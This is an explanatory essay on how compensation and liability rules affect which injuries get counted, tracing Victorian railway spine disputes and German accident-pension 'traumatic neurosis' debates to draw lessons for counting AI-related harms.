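# How liability and compensation rules shape which AI harms are recognised

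## How payment for injury changes what gets counted

Liability law determines who pays when one person or company injures another, and compensation schemes pay some injured people without a lawsuit. An insurer's claims file or a court's docket is often the first count of injuries from a new technology, and sometimes the only one. These counts depend on the payment rules, because an injury that nobody pays for may never be recorded. Once an injury qualifies for payment, patients watch for it, doctors name it in their notes and lawyers advertise for cases.

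A jump in claims after compensation becomes available is hard to interpret. Compensation may have uncovered harm that already existed, led people to file an old complaint under a new heading, kept them ill for longer, or drawn claims from people with no injury. Victorian doctors argued over these explanations for railway spine, their name for passengers' lasting complaints after train crashes, and lawsuits over psychological harm from chatbots have reopened the argument.

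So far, there are few ways to count AI harms other than through compensation claims. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake sexual images as well documented, but finds limited systematic data on how common and how severe they are. Claims will fill part of that gap. They will also influence recognition, meaning that courts or doctors accept a harm as real, or that official statistics include it. A harm can have one of these kinds of recognition for decades without the others.

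### The legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money. A surgeon who amputates the wrong leg has probably committed one, to use an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). The most familiar tort is negligence, where the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. If a kettle's defective handle snaps and the owner is scalded, the maker owes damages however good its quality checks were, but the owner still has to prove that the handle was defective and that the defect caused the burn. In the United States nearly all of this is state law, so the same injury can be worth a lawsuit in one state but not another.

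Damages, the money a court awards, cover bills and lost wages and can also cover pain and suffering. Two drivers with identical $500 physiotherapy bills may receive very different sums if one of them still cannot sleep for neck pain. That part of the loss attracts suspicion because there is no invoice for it. RAND's *How Big Is the Price Tag for Excess Auto Injury Claims?*, a research brief from the 1990s, treats access to damages for pain and suffering as an incentive to claim too much. It counts as "excess" both staged crashes, in which perhaps no one was hurt, and the padding of claims for real injuries.

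No-fault compensation is payment from a fund or an insurer without proof that anyone was to blame. New Zealand has the best-known general scheme. According to Te Ara's *Workplace safety and accident compensation*, a royal commission under Owen Woodhouse proposed in the 1960s that the state insure everyone against personal injury around the clock, and that New Zealanders give up the right to sue for it in return. A tourist who slips on a wet step at a Wellington hotel can get help with her treatment costs without anyone deciding whether the hotel was at fault. But ACC, the public body that runs the scheme, explains in *What we do* that the limits set by Parliament exclude illness, conditions related to ageing and emotional issues, so the dispute shifts from whose fault the injury was to whether it was an accident.

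Whatever the scheme, someone usually has to decide what caused the injury. Lawyers distinguish general causation, which is whether something can cause an injury in anyone, from specific causation, which is whether it caused this person's injury. In *Differential Etiology*, Sanders, Faigman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a woman who developed diabetes after taking the cholesterol drug Lipitor on and off for several years. Researchers can compare diabetes rates in people who take such drugs and people who do not, but that comparison cannot establish whether Lipitor caused her diabetes, because her age, high body-mass index, high blood pressure and diabetic parent also put her at risk.

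Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people develop an illness anyway, and 15 in every 1,000 among those who take a certain drug. The drug accounts for about five of the fifteen cases, but if nothing else distinguishes the patients, no one can tell which five, and each patient has a one-in-three chance of being among them. An American civil claimant has to show that the drug more likely than not caused her illness, so on this evidence all fifteen lose, and the court recognises none of the five injuries an epidemiologist would count. Sanders and colleagues note that most courts have resisted the obvious remedy of paying each claimant a fraction of her damages in proportion to the added risk. British courts can use a more forgiving test, under which a more than trivial contribution to the harm can be enough. Legislatures can go further and create a presumption, a rule that a court treats a fact as proved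 unless the other side disproves it.

### From injury to recorded claim

Most injuries that go uncounted drop out long before they could reach a court. The standard account, *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981), divides the path to a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is recognising that an experience was injurious. Blaming is holding someone responsible for it and believing that something could be done. Claiming is asking that party for a remedy.

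For technological injuries, it helps to divide the path more finely into noticing, attributing, blaming, claiming and being believed. The shipyard workers in the 1981 article assumed for years that anyone who installed insulation for a decade would end up short of breath. They noticed the injury when they began to see the breathlessness as a problem. A worker then had to attribute it to asbestos rather than to age or cigarettes, and blame the employer or the manufacturer. Then he had to file a claim, and a doctor, an insurer or a jury had to believe him.

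Felstiner and colleagues held that most of the attrition between injury and dispute occurs early, and that the level of disputing in a society may depend more on what people first perceive as an injury than on anything they decide later. American survey data fit the first point. In one national survey, 26% of serious injuries and illnesses led the patient to think somebody else was responsible, 7% led to a request for compensation and 2.4% to a lawsuit. Many of those illnesses were surely nobody's fault, so the drop doesn't measure how many wrongs went unpunished. In the same survey, only 29% of people hurt or made ill at work filed for workers' compensation. The most common reason people gave for not filing was that nobody was at fault, even though workers' compensation doesn't require fault.

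Publicity can move thousands of people closer to making a claim at once. After a Chicago television programme featured a woman who had won damages from the police over a strip search during a routine traffic stop, hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. Some lawyers talk clients out of good grievances, while others enlarge small ones. Felstiner and colleagues therefore warned against treating litigation rates as a measurement, since people can "produce" them, just as they can crime rates.

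Distortions also arise at the last step, being believed. In *Clinical and demographic associations of recorded feigning in functional neurological disorder*, Berlot, Pollak and colleagues (2025) examined records from an international health network for 143,471 people with the disorder, whose seizures, weakness or other symptoms arise from how the nervous system works, without structural damage to explain them. Doctors had recorded deliberate faking, either for gain or to receive medical care, in 2.2% of them. After diagnosis, 1.36% were recorded as malingering, compared with 0.17% of people newly diagnosed with multiple sclerosis. Doctors applied the label more often to men, Black patients and people with a history of HIV or viral hepatitis, which the researchers interpreted as possible clinician bias. These records reflect doctors' suspicions, so they cannot show how many patients were faking.

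### Five effects on the count

Payment rules can change the number of recorded claims in five ways, and only one of them changes how ill people are.

| Effect | What happens | Actual injury | Recorded claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Compensation brings to light injuries that already existed but that people had not noticed or reported | Unchanged | Rise |
| Relabelling | People move existing complaints under the name or cause that attracts payment | Unchanged | Rise under one heading, fall under others |
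| Prolongation | The claim process or the prospect of payment makes real symptoms last longer or feel worse, without deceit | Longer or worse | Stay open longer |
| Feigning | Someone deliberately invents or exaggerates symptoms for gain | Unchanged | Rise |
| Suppression | Legal rules keep people from noticing, studying or reporting real injuries | Unchanged | Fall |

The telephone calls in Chicago are an example of detection, because the searches had already happened. New Zealand's boundary encourages relabelling, since a sixty-year-old man with a bad back has good reason to attribute it to lifting a heavy box. Suppression is harder to observe because it results in missing information. For instance, a company might stop studying side effects because opposing lawyers could obtain the results through court-ordered disclosure of documents.

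Feigning is the effect of compensation that people suspect first, but three other things resemble it, the most important being functional symptoms. *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder* (Yogarajah, Teodoro and Agrawal, 2026) describes a bedside test called Hoover's sign, in which a weak leg regains strength when the patient's attention goes elsewhere and weakens again when it returns. Neurologists treat this as a positive sign of the disorder, but to a suspicious insurer it looks like faking. According to the paper, the sign alone cannot distinguish between the two.

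Patients can report their symptoms inaccurately without lying. In one study, patients kept tremor diaries for five days while a wearable device measured the tremor. Those with functional tremor overestimated how long they shook by 65%, and those with tremor from other neurological disease overestimated it by 28%. No test reliably identifies intent, but feigning is exposed by a confession or a gross mismatch between what claimants report and what they do, such as when a man who says he cannot walk is caught on surveillance video playing football.

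Secondary gain is the benefit that comes with being ill, such as money, time off or other people's care. Every successful claimant has some, even one who lost a leg, so its presence doesn't show whether a claimant is honest. *A case report and literature review of cognitive malingering and psychopathology* stresses that a patient can have a genuine disorder and also fabricate symptoms.

Expecting harm can also produce symptoms, which is known as the nocebo effect. *Frequency of Adverse Events in the Placebo Arms of COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* (Haas, Bender and colleagues, 2022) pooled reports covering 45,380 participants and found that 35% of those who received a dummy injection reported symptoms affecting the whole body after the first dose. Some of them would have had a headache anyway, so the figure is an upper limit for the nocebo effect. Experiments with wireless technology isolate the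 effect better. About 3–5% of people attribute symptoms to the radio waves from phones and similar devices, according to *What is the effect of alarmist media and radiofrequency electromagnetic field (RF‐EMF) exposure on salivary cortisol and non-specific symptoms?* (2025). These people are suffering, but they are wrong about the cause. In blinded trials they cannot tell whether the field is on, and a sham exposure, or just the belief in one, has been enough to set off symptoms, as *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* recounts.

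In the related prolongation effect, litigation sustains an illness that something else started. Yogarajah and colleagues argue that adversarial litigation can keep functional symptoms going because claimants must repeatedly describe and defend them, often to sceptics, and improvement feels risky until the case is over. They add that this also happens to people whose injuries show up on a scan.

### A worked example

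Suppose a new product injures 1,000 people. Of these, 40% notice that something is wrong, 25% of those who notice blame the product, and 20% of those who blame it file a claim:

1,000 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 20 claims

Now a court rules that the injury is payable, newspapers cover the case and law firms advertise. Among those who have noticed, the share who blame the product rises to 75%, and the share of blamers who claim rises to 40%:

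1,000 × 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 120 claims

The sixfold rise in claims comes entirely from detecting more of the existing injuries, since the product has not hurt any more people. But the same newspapers also reach the product's 100,000 uninjured users. If one in a thousand of them honestly mistakes another problem for the injury and files a claim, that adds 100 claims, for a total of 220.

Someone with only the claims data sees a rise from 20 to 220. That total includes many people who are not injured, yet it severely underestimates the number who are. A sceptic would be correct to say that 45% of the claimants do not have the injury, and a campaigner would be correct to say that 880 injured people are still missing from the count.

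The result depends heavily on the error rate among the uninjured because there are so many of them. If that rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, there would be 1,000 mistaken claims, and about one claim in nine would be genuine. Such rates seem plausible given the wireless figures. If 3% of 100,000 users attributed symptoms to a product, one in thirty of those would have to file to produce the 100 mistaken claims. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in February 2026, so one mistaken claim per 100,000 users would come to at least 7,000.

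### Data that would separate the explanations

The most direct way to investigate a surge in claims is to measure injury outside the claims system. This could be done with death registers, hospital admissions, or medical examinations of a random sample of users, whether or not they have claimed. If detection explains the surge, these measures should show that the injuries existed before the rules changed. Surveys can influence their own results, however. Felstiner and colleagues pointed out that asking shipyard workers about their breathing may change what they notice, and that the problem is worse for purely psychological injuries. Much of the harm people now allege against chatbots is of this kind.

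Comparison groups help identify mistaken claims. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), written for American judges, explains that epidemiology tests whether exposure in a population is associated with a change in how often a disease occurs. A thousand claimants with insomnia is little evidence that a product causes it until someone has counted insomnia among similar people who never used the product. Outside randomised trials, such studies are observational, so the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, lonely people may both sleep badly and talk to chatbots at night.

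Changes in law that leave exposure unchanged come closest to an experiment on compensation. If a state stops paying for pain and suffering after car crashes, the crashes are no less severe the next day, so any sudden drop in neck-injury claims has to come from the rules. The drop alone does not show which effect caused it. If surveys find as much neck pain as before, either the old rules had led to real complaints being detected or relabelled, or the new rules are suppressing them. A matching rise under another diagnosis would point to relabelling. If injured people who file no claim now recover sooner by a measure unrelated to payment, prolongation is the better explanation. Feigned claims should disappear without any change in health.

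This method suits cars because they change slowly. AI companies replace their models several times a year, so a new liability rule and a new product may well arrive in the same quarter, and either could be the cause if claims then fall.

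## Railway spine in Britain and the United States

By 1864 Britain's railways were killing about 36 people a year and injuring about 700, according to Lenny Grant's *The rise and fall of railway spine* (2026). Doctors were most puzzled by passengers who climbed out of a wreck, went home and fell ill days or weeks later. They slept badly, dreamed of collisions and heard noises in their ears. Some trembled, lost their memory or could no longer move a limb. One man who had reported no injury gave up work the next day because he saw the terrified faces of his fellow passengers whenever he tried to read or write. Charles Dickens, who survived the crash at Staplehurst in 1865, wrote to friends about his nightmares and his dread of trains.

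Anyone counting the injured at the trackside would have missed these people. They came to notice when they asked the railway company for money.

Passengers who came home from a collision with back pain sued for negligence under the common law, the rules judges had built up case by case. Histories of the condition, including Lenny Grant's, often connect these suits with the Fatal Accidents Act of 1846, known as Lord Campbell's Act, and an amendment of 1864, but both Acts dealt with deaths. Until 1846 the common law gave a dead man's family no claim for his loss. The 1846 Act let his wife, parents and children claim against any wrongdoer, not just a railway, if he could have sued had he lived, so Parliament assumed that survivors could already sue. The 1864 Act let the relatives bring the case themselves if the executor failed to do so within six months. For survivors, a collision between two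 trains was good evidence of carelessness, so the harder part was proving that the crash had caused their symptoms.

Courts needed doctors to assess such injuries, and the doctors disagreed. Frederic Skey, a surgeon at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, complained in an 1857 lecture that courts were badly suited to judging medical facts. He had given sceptical evidence about a man who claimed concussion of the brain and spine after a baggage cart struck him, and who had since gone snipe shooting and rowed in rough water. The man won £2,000. His outings suggest that he was feigning, though someone with headaches and bad nerves might still be able to spend a day shooting.

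In *Medical Evidence in Railway Accidents* (1868), the Sheffield physician John Charles Hall described a trial in which two teachers from the same medical school gave opposite opinions about the nature of an injury and how long it would last, though doctors of their experience seldom differed so widely at the bedside. Hall, whom claimants consulted as often as companies did, suspected that claimants' doctors too readily believed what patients told them, while companies' doctors relied on signs they could observe. He also complained of lawsuits "got up on speculation" to earn legal costs, in which the injured person received little of the money. When a solicitor asked him to examine a client and take notes for the trial, Hall asked how the solicitor knew that his evidence would be any use. He had the company's doctor join the examination, and the two sides settled.

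### Erichsen's concussion of the spine

John Eric Erichsen, a surgeon at University College Hospital in London, gave the claimants a theory in six lectures in 1866, which he expanded into *On Concussion of the Spine* (1875). He held that a violent jolt could damage the spinal cord without breaking the backbone or marking the skin. He thought the immediate damage was probably molecular, and that inflammation of the cord and its membranes could follow and perhaps spread to the brain. This would explain why a passenger might feel well just after an accident and be an invalid by the next month.

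Erichsen used two comparisons to explain how a passenger could be badly hurt without a visible wound. A magnet struck with a hammer can lose its force and look the same. A watchmaker had also told him that when a dropped watch's glass breaks, the works usually survive, but when the glass stays whole, the jolt has usually stopped the movement. By that reasoning, an unmarked passenger was no less likely to be badly hurt, and possibly more so. Erichsen also thought the symptoms were less common in people who had serious injuries elsewhere.

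Nobody could refute Erichsen's theory on a living patient, because no instrument could examine the spinal cord. An autopsy couldn't refute it either, since any inflammation seen under the microscope supported the theory, and a cord that looked normal could still have had molecular damage. Erichsen acknowledged that the first changes in the cord were unknown and that anatomists had little to go on.

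Erichsen always denied that the condition was peculiar to railways. Of the 53 numbered cases in his 1875 book, the list of contents identifies only a dozen as railway accidents. Other patients had fallen from horses or carriages, and one from a bathing machine. Five had been hurt while hunting, and people injured that way did not usually have a company to sue. He traced the condition back to the Count de Lordat, a French officer whose carriage went down an embankment in the 1760s and who died after a four-year decline.

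These cases are some evidence against the charge that lawsuits produced the illness, but they also show how many different conditions Erichsen had put under one name. One of the hunting injuries ended in a crooked spine and abscesses, which sounds like tuberculosis. The heading of another case leaves open whether the symptoms came from a fall in a gymnasium or from syphilis. If a patient like that had been in a train crash, his lawyer could have presented an old disease as a new injury without anyone lying.

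### Page's reply

Herbert Page answered Erichsen in 1883 with *Injuries of the Spine and Spinal Cord*. Page was surgeon to the London and North Western Railway, one of the companies that paid these claims, and his book included an analysis of 234 cases. He argued that jolts hardly ever damaged the spinal cord if the backbone stayed intact. In his view, many claimants had strained muscles and ligaments, which hurt for a long time but did not lead to paralysis. He considered the rest of their symptoms functional and thought fright was enough to start them. He described a railway worker who was found in a state of collapse, apparently after an engine had run over his foot, although the wheel had only taken off the heel of his boot and his foot was unhurt.

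Anatomical evidence supported Page. In *Possible Cerebral Origin of the Symptoms Usually Classed Under "Railway Spine"* (1883), the Boston physician G. L. Walton pointed out that the spinal cord hangs in a canal much wider than itself, cushioned by fat and fluid, while the much heavier brain sits close against the skull. Patients who complained about their backs were also nearly always irritable, tearful and unable to concentrate, and damage to the spinal cord could not explain these symptoms.

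Page went too far when he wrote that he knew of no case in which simple concussion of the spine had caused a passing paralysis. The American surgeon William Hunt reported one, a boy shot in the back in 1881. The bullet had come to rest against a vertebra and the boy's legs were partly paralysed, but he recovered quickly and completely. A bullet is much more violent than a jolt in a railway carriage, but some train passengers also had damaged spinal cords. The Philadelphia neurologist Francis Dercum, in *Remarks on Spinal Injuries, More Especially "Railway Spine"* (1889), retold the case of a woman who seemed unhurt after a collision, lost the use of her legs within days and died six weeks after the accident. Her doctor, William Gowers, found inflammation along the cord.

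The choice between the two theories affected what a claim was worth. Dercum told an audience of lawyers and doctors that separating organic disease from functional disorder was vital, because it changed both the patient's prospects and the result of the suit. A claim for organic injury was also less likely to fail in law. In 1888 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Britain's colonies, refused damages to a woman in Victoria, Australia, who had fallen seriously ill after a gatekeeper let her buggy onto a railway crossing and a train narrowly missed it. The judges refused because her illness came from terror without a physical injury, and English judges did not begin to abandon that position until 1901. Such a rule might defeat a claimant whose doctor agreed with Page, but not one with a molecular injury of the cord.

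Page's theory therefore suited the railway company that employed him as a surgeon, but he didn't use it to call the patients frauds. He accepted that some remained ill for years. He also described two who had died within six weeks of an accident from what he took to be nervous shock alone, a conclusion the company can't have welcomed.

Within a decade most of the profession had accepted Page's views. A review of his second book, *Railway Injuries* (1892), reported that they were generally accepted in Britain and abroad. Erichsen, by then retired, largely agreed. In a letter to a Texas doctor, printed as *Railroad Spine* (1894), he wrote that his "concussion of the spine" was now called traumatic neurasthenia, meaning nervous exhaustion after an injury. "The morbid states are the same, and the symptoms identical," he wrote. The symptoms were the same, but the new name no longer implied a damaged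 spinal cord, which had been the main point of the old one.

### The American railway surgeons

Erichsen's book had quickly reached the United States, where courts often cited it. Dercum repeated one writer's estimate that railways in the United States and England had paid at least $20 million in damages in about a dozen years. The American companies employed their own surgeons, who examined claimants and testified at trials, and by the 1890s these surgeons were holding conventions. At one in Galveston, Texas, the railway attorney Clark Bell called railway spine "a vampire" and said it had been invented to win enormous verdicts. W. B. Outten, a railway surgeon from St Louis, blamed the neurologists who recognised it.

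In September 1894, a Texas medical journal published a rebuttal, an editorial titled *Railway Spine* and signed A. J. S. It said that "men not trained not to know it" had little difficulty recognising the condition. It argued that the near-unanimity of doctors paid by the railway companies was at least as suspicious as a claimant's rapid recovery after being compensated, and harder to explain.

W. W. Grant, who worked for the Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railway, put the surgeons' case more moderately in *Railway Spine and Litigation Symptoms* (1898). He held that Erichsen's writings had done more than anything else in that generation to give railway spine claims standing, though Erichsen had not intended this. Erichsen had warned readers that railway claims would impress them more with people's ingenuity than with their honesty. Grant took the phrase "litigation symptoms" from an English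 jurist and used it for complaints that never clear up until the claim is settled.

Grant's main example was a Denver milliner of 34 who was asleep in a Pullman car during a collision in Kansas. The officials and local surgeon at the scene found no passenger hurt, and her own doctor found only a slight cold. The company then sent Grant, who found that her upper back hurt when she bent forward or when he pressed on it. He thought her sleeping position could well have strained muscles and ligaments. But he felt sure from her manner that she would want a lot of money, so he kept seeing her for several months to watch developments. During one examination, a neurologist asked her whether riding in streetcars affected her oddly. She said it did, and Grant believed she would never have noticed if the neurologist had not asked.

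She demanded $2,000, turned down an offer of $500 and sued for $15,000. Grant testified that she was probably as healthy as any woman in Denver, and that if she was suffering, it was from litigation symptoms, which would last until the case ended. Under cross-examination the neurologist conceded that she "might have hysteria", then the usual name for functional symptoms. The jury awarded her $700. Grant often saw her in the street afterwards and was sure she was well.

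Grant's diagnosis was as hard to refute as Erichsen's. If the milliner had recovered before the trial, Grant could have concluded that she had not been badly hurt. Because she was still ill, Grant could attribute her illness to the litigation, and her good health afterwards seemed to confirm this, although a strained back that healed in two or three years would have followed the same course.

Dercum made the best attempt to settle whether railway spine had an organic cause. He had started out closer to Erichsen's view, saying in 1889 that lasting damage to the cord from blows that spared the backbone was no longer a matter of opinion. In 1895 he published autopsies of two people diagnosed with railway spine. Both had been disabled for years, yet, as Lenny Grant recounts, careful examination of the brain and cord under the microscope "gave no decided result". Two autopsies cannot show that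 no passenger ever had a damaged cord, and Gowers had already found one who did. A microscope of the 1890s could not rule out a molecular change either, but it could have shown the lasting inflammation that Erichsen expected, and it did not. X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered late in 1895, let doctors see a living patient's backbone but not the cord inside it.

### Illness without a claim

People with nothing to claim had these symptoms too, so compensation did not create them. Walton described a railway fireman who fell from his engine and made no claim for damages. He became excitable, despondent and prone to weeping. His left side was weak and numb, the numbness stopped sharply at the midline, and he had partly lost his sight, hearing, smell and taste on that side. The feeling came back for a while when his doctors held a magnet near him. Many doctors attributed that effect to the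 patient's mind, and Walton replied that it proved the disorder functional whether or not they were right. The 1894 editorial cited a doctor named Potts, who had reported eighteen similar patients with no chance of bringing a suit. Hall had often seen such symptoms after railway accidents in people with no wish to deceive.

The clearest example is Dercum's account of a cheerful middle-aged woman, whom he had known for years, who was thrown on her back when her train hit a freight engine. She became nervous and depressed and burst into tears for no reason. Without what Dercum called "the balm of damages", she began to improve after about eight months and was almost well after a year, apart from an occasional backache.

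These reports show that the illness could occur without a lawsuit, but not how often it did, because doctors published the cases they found striking. Comparing whole groups would be better, and sceptics cited two such comparisons. Outten had found few cases among railway employees compared with passengers, and the Scottish physician Byron Bramwell reported that English coal miners, who had plenty of accidents, did not get railway spine at all. This suggested that the illness went with the chance of being paid, which was limited for workers. For most of the century, judges in both countries had refused to let a worker sue his employer for a workmate's carelessness, and legislators had only partly relaxed the rule by the 1890s.

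Ludwig Bruns, a German neurologist, suggested that the miners might have had the same illness but said nothing because there was no use in speaking. If so, Bramwell had found the suppression effect. Bramwell's figures fit both explanations, and only an examination of miners who had been in accidents, whether or not they complained, could have decided between them. Besides having different legal rights, miners knew that the roof might fall, while passengers might be asleep when a train crashed.

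Doctors would probably now diagnose some of the passengers with post-traumatic stress disorder. The man who kept seeing terrified faces had one of its defining symptoms, and Dickens had two others, nightmares and avoidance of trains. Walton's fireman seems more likely to have had functional neurological disorder. These retrospective diagnoses are uncertain because Victorian doctors recorded what they thought of their patients far more fully than what the patients said. But evidence from the First World War strongly supported Page's view. Army doctors attributed shell shock to tiny brain injuries from nearby explosions, much as Erichsen might have done, until they found the same symptoms in soldiers who had never been near an explosion.

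Compensation did create a demand for a diagnosis, and it gave claimants and their lawyers a reason to prefer an organic one. That preference could do harm. *Traumatic Neurasthenia with Illustrative Cases*, a Glasgow thesis from about 1905, was written by a medical officer to several railway companies who had examined 88 claimants. One was a commercial traveller of 38, badly shaken in his carriage but not visibly injured. His own doctors diagnosed concussion of the brain and spinal cord and thought that paralysis or insanity might well follow. The man became terrified of settling for too little, and his illness dragged on and grew worse. He eventually accepted a tenth of what he had claimed, and four years later he was completely well.

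The company's doctor blamed the frightening diagnosis for prolonging the illness, and he was probably right, although he had an obvious interest in saying so. Page believed that litigation could also slow recovery, even in patients whose honesty nobody doubted. Litigation did not always have this effect. Dercum treated a woman who developed weakness and numbness down her left side after a streetcar collision. She sued for damages, but made most of her recovery about six months before the trial.

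A settlement did not always end the illness, although Grant's theory implied that it should. The thesis reported several bad outcomes, which its author had no reason to exaggerate, since he was arguing that such patients did better than most doctors supposed. A builder of 58 fell onto a platform in August 1899 when his train moved off as he was getting out. The company settled with him the following year. In July 1905 he still had headaches and backache, and his memory was so poor that he had to carry a note of the address he was going to whenever he went out.

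## Compensation neurosis, from German accident pensions to studies after settlement

A British passenger who settled with a railway company received one payment and had nothing more to gain by being ill, whereas an injured German worker received a pension that lasted only as long as the disability. Germany adopted its accident insurance law on 6 July 1884, under Chancellor Otto von Bismarck, when no other country had one like it. Before then, workers had to prove that their employer was at fault, which was often hopeless, according to the *Brief History* published by DGUV, the umbrella body of German accident insurers.

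Under the new law, a worker had to show only that a workplace accident had disabled him. From the fourteenth week he could receive up to two-thirds of his lost earnings. Employers paid for the scheme and ran it through industrial syndicates, but a worker could appeal to an arbitration court and then to the Imperial Insurance Office in Berlin. Because blame no longer mattered, the disputes were about what was wrong with the worker and whether the accident had caused it, and in practice doctors decided both questions.

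In 1889 the Imperial Insurance Office told the syndicates to accept nervous illness after an accident as grounds for a pension, even if the worker had no visible injury. Brunner's *Trauma in Court* follows one early claimant, a construction worker named Wilhelm H. In June 1887 he was standing in a pit when the handle of a loaded wheelbarrow hit him in the face. He worked on until lunchtime, but headaches, dizziness and insomnia followed. He drew a full pension until July 1889, when his doctor declared him fit. He appealed and lost. Hermann Oppenheim, a neurologist at Berlin's Charité hospital, then certified that the blow had caused a severe nervous illness, while the employers' expert blamed old rheumatism.

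The Imperial Insurance Office thought Oppenheim's report did not fit its own impression of H., so it asked Berlin's medical faculty for an opinion. After five more weeks of examinations in hospital, the professors reported that H. was pale, trembled and startled easily, and could not work at all. Four years later his payments fell to a quarter of the full pension, with no explanation.

Oppenheim called the illness traumatic neurosis. He held that an accident could harm the nervous system through the physical jolt, through fright or through both. One of his patients was a train driver who had seen a collision coming and prevented it at the last moment. But Oppenheim also believed, as Erichsen had, in damage too fine to see, which Holdorff (2011), in *The fight for 'traumatic neurosis', 1889-1916*, describes as molecular change in the tissue. Oppenheim was pessimistic about recovery. Of the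 33 patients in the first edition of his book, six improved markedly and none recovered fully.

In the second edition, 38 of the 42 cases were industrial workers or railway employees hurt at work, which made traumatic neurosis look like a disease of insured people. Oppenheim argued that the claims system sent him those patients. He wrote that wealthier people could have the same illness but might not seek compensation.

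### Greed or fear

Many of his colleagues preferred a different explanation. In 1895 the neurologist Adolf Strümpell coined the word *Begehrungsvorstellungen*, roughly "greedy ideas". On this view, an accident caused nervous symptoms that would normally have passed. They persisted, without being feigned, when a weak-willed worker became preoccupied with the thought of a secure income, encouraged by relatives and legal advisers.

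Adolph Seeligmüller, a neurologist in Halle, was more interested in feigning. He warned of sly malingerers who had learned their symptoms in clinics and hospitals, which he called "the universities of malingering". He admitted no more than four suspects at a time and kept them for at least a fortnight. A trusted assistant slept nearby and checked on them without warning, day and night.

Oppenheim agreed that claiming could make people worse, but he blamed fear. A claimant who appealed might see ten or twelve doctors, any of whom might think he was lying, while his family's income depended on the result. If he improved once he had his pension, the reason could be relief rather than fraud. Strümpell had said much the same in 1888, though he later blamed greed.

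Both theories predicted that patients would recover slowly during the claim and better afterwards, so improvement after a decision could not show which theory was right. Oppenheim's remedy was quick decisions, while his opponents wanted smaller pensions or none. Some doctors proposed paying a lump sum, as English courts did, so that nobody would lose money by getting better.

In Oppenheim's experience, far more patients failed to improve after the proceedings than improved. This is only weak evidence against the simple form of both theories, because a German pension was never completely secure. H. lost his when a doctor pronounced him healthy, and anyone who knew of such a case had reason to dread the next examination, or to want to be found still ill.

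Doctors had said that fighting for a pension could make workers ill. Around 1900 some workers said this had happened to them and claimed compensation for "pension-struggle neurosis". The courts rejected their claims.

The two sides also disagreed about how many claimants were faking. Oppenheim found that six of the 76 patients he had observed in his clinic were feigning or blaming an old illness on an accident. Other doctors' estimates ranged from 5–10% of claimants to between a quarter and a third. At a congress in 1893 one doctor argued that catching a patient pretending did not disprove the diagnosis, since pretending was part of hysteria. By that reasoning, it is hard to think of any observation that could have counted against the diagnosis.

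### How many claims there were

German doctors published hundreds of papers on these patients, and the dispute lasted five decades. Yet most estimates of the time put nervous disorders at no more than 2% of accident pension claims, and a 1900 survey of four years of claims in one industrial syndicate found less than 1%. By 1913 the scheme was paying more than a million people. If 2% of them had nervous disorders, that would be about 20,000 pensions, a large number but unlikely to ruin the insurers.

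Brunner attributes the alarm to the nature of the illness and to class prejudice. Doctors had no wound to inspect, the symptoms often began late, the accident could be trivial, and most people in the same accident stayed well. Bismarck had meant his insurance to draw workers away from socialism, but some doctors suspected it was having the opposite effect. Seeligmüller approvingly quoted a letter claiming that Social Democrats were using clinics to train patients to fake illness.

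The number of nervous claims rose sharply after 1889, and opponents of the pensions argued that the law was causing the illness. But claims would have risen anyway, because before 1889 a worker with these symptoms had no pension to claim for them, and the insured population grew from almost 4 million in 1886 to 18 million in 1900. According to Moser's *Der Arzt im Kampf gegen »Begehrlichkeit und Rentensucht« im deutschen Kaiserreich*, Ludwig Bruns, the neurologist who had doubted that English miners were free of such illness, also attributed the rise to growing industry, more traffic and a more hurried pace of work, all of which meant more accidents.

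The low percentages may be undercounts, because a worker with a crushed hand and lasting tremors could claim for the hand, and his tremors might never be recorded. Only a survey of nervous symptoms among workers before 1889, repeated some years later, could have shown how much existing illness the decision had uncovered and how much new illness it had added.

### Oppenheim's defeat and the 1926 ruling

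The First World War turned neurosis claims from a small expense for insurers into a threat to the state's finances. Soldiers came back from the front trembling, mute or unable to walk, often with no wound, and Oppenheim revived his theory to explain their symptoms. German psychiatrists and neurologists met in Munich in September 1916 to debate it. *Central European psychiatry* (Freis, 2021) describes how speaker after speaker attacked Oppenheim's theory. Max Nonne hypnotised patients in front of the audience to show that their symptoms were hysterical. Robert Gaupp pointed out that these symptoms were uncommon among prisoners of war and the seriously wounded, who had nothing to gain from them.

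This was good evidence against hidden nerve damage, which hypnosis could not have repaired and capture should not have prevented, but much weaker evidence of greed. A prisoner of war could no longer get out of the trenches by making a claim, but he also no longer had to fear going back, so Gaupp's comparison fits Oppenheim's emphasis on fear about as well as it fits a wish for a pension.

Doctors also openly opposed Oppenheim's doctrine on economic grounds. In a summary quoted by Moser, Nonne denied any organic change and added that the doctrine was dangerous in practice because it would influence medical assessments and so harm the state's economic interests. Freis names two reasons for the long hostility to Oppenheim, who was Jewish: antisemitism among German doctors and fear of what the welfare state would cost. Doctors did not always act on the new consensus. Gaupp seems to have granted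 pensions more readily than his speeches suggest, and according to Holdorff, experts stopped using traumatic neurosis in legal assessments only after the war.

A 1920 pension law recognised mental injury in veterans, over the objections of leading psychiatrists. For injured workers, however, the Imperial Insurance Office ruled on 24 September 1926 that an accident was not an essential cause of disability if the worker was disabled only by the idea that he was ill, or by more or less conscious wishes. This applied even if the accident had given him the idea or the compensation procedure had strengthened it.

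Under the ruling, such a man might be genuinely unable to work, but the accident did not count as the reason, so the syndicate owed him nothing. Oppenheim's argument from fear also failed, because a claimant could no longer rely on harm done by the procedure. Moser quotes a milder summary from 1960, under which such a neurosis still counted as an illness if the claimant did not realise that it rested on his wishes alone. Doctors would then have had to judge how well a patient understood his own motives.

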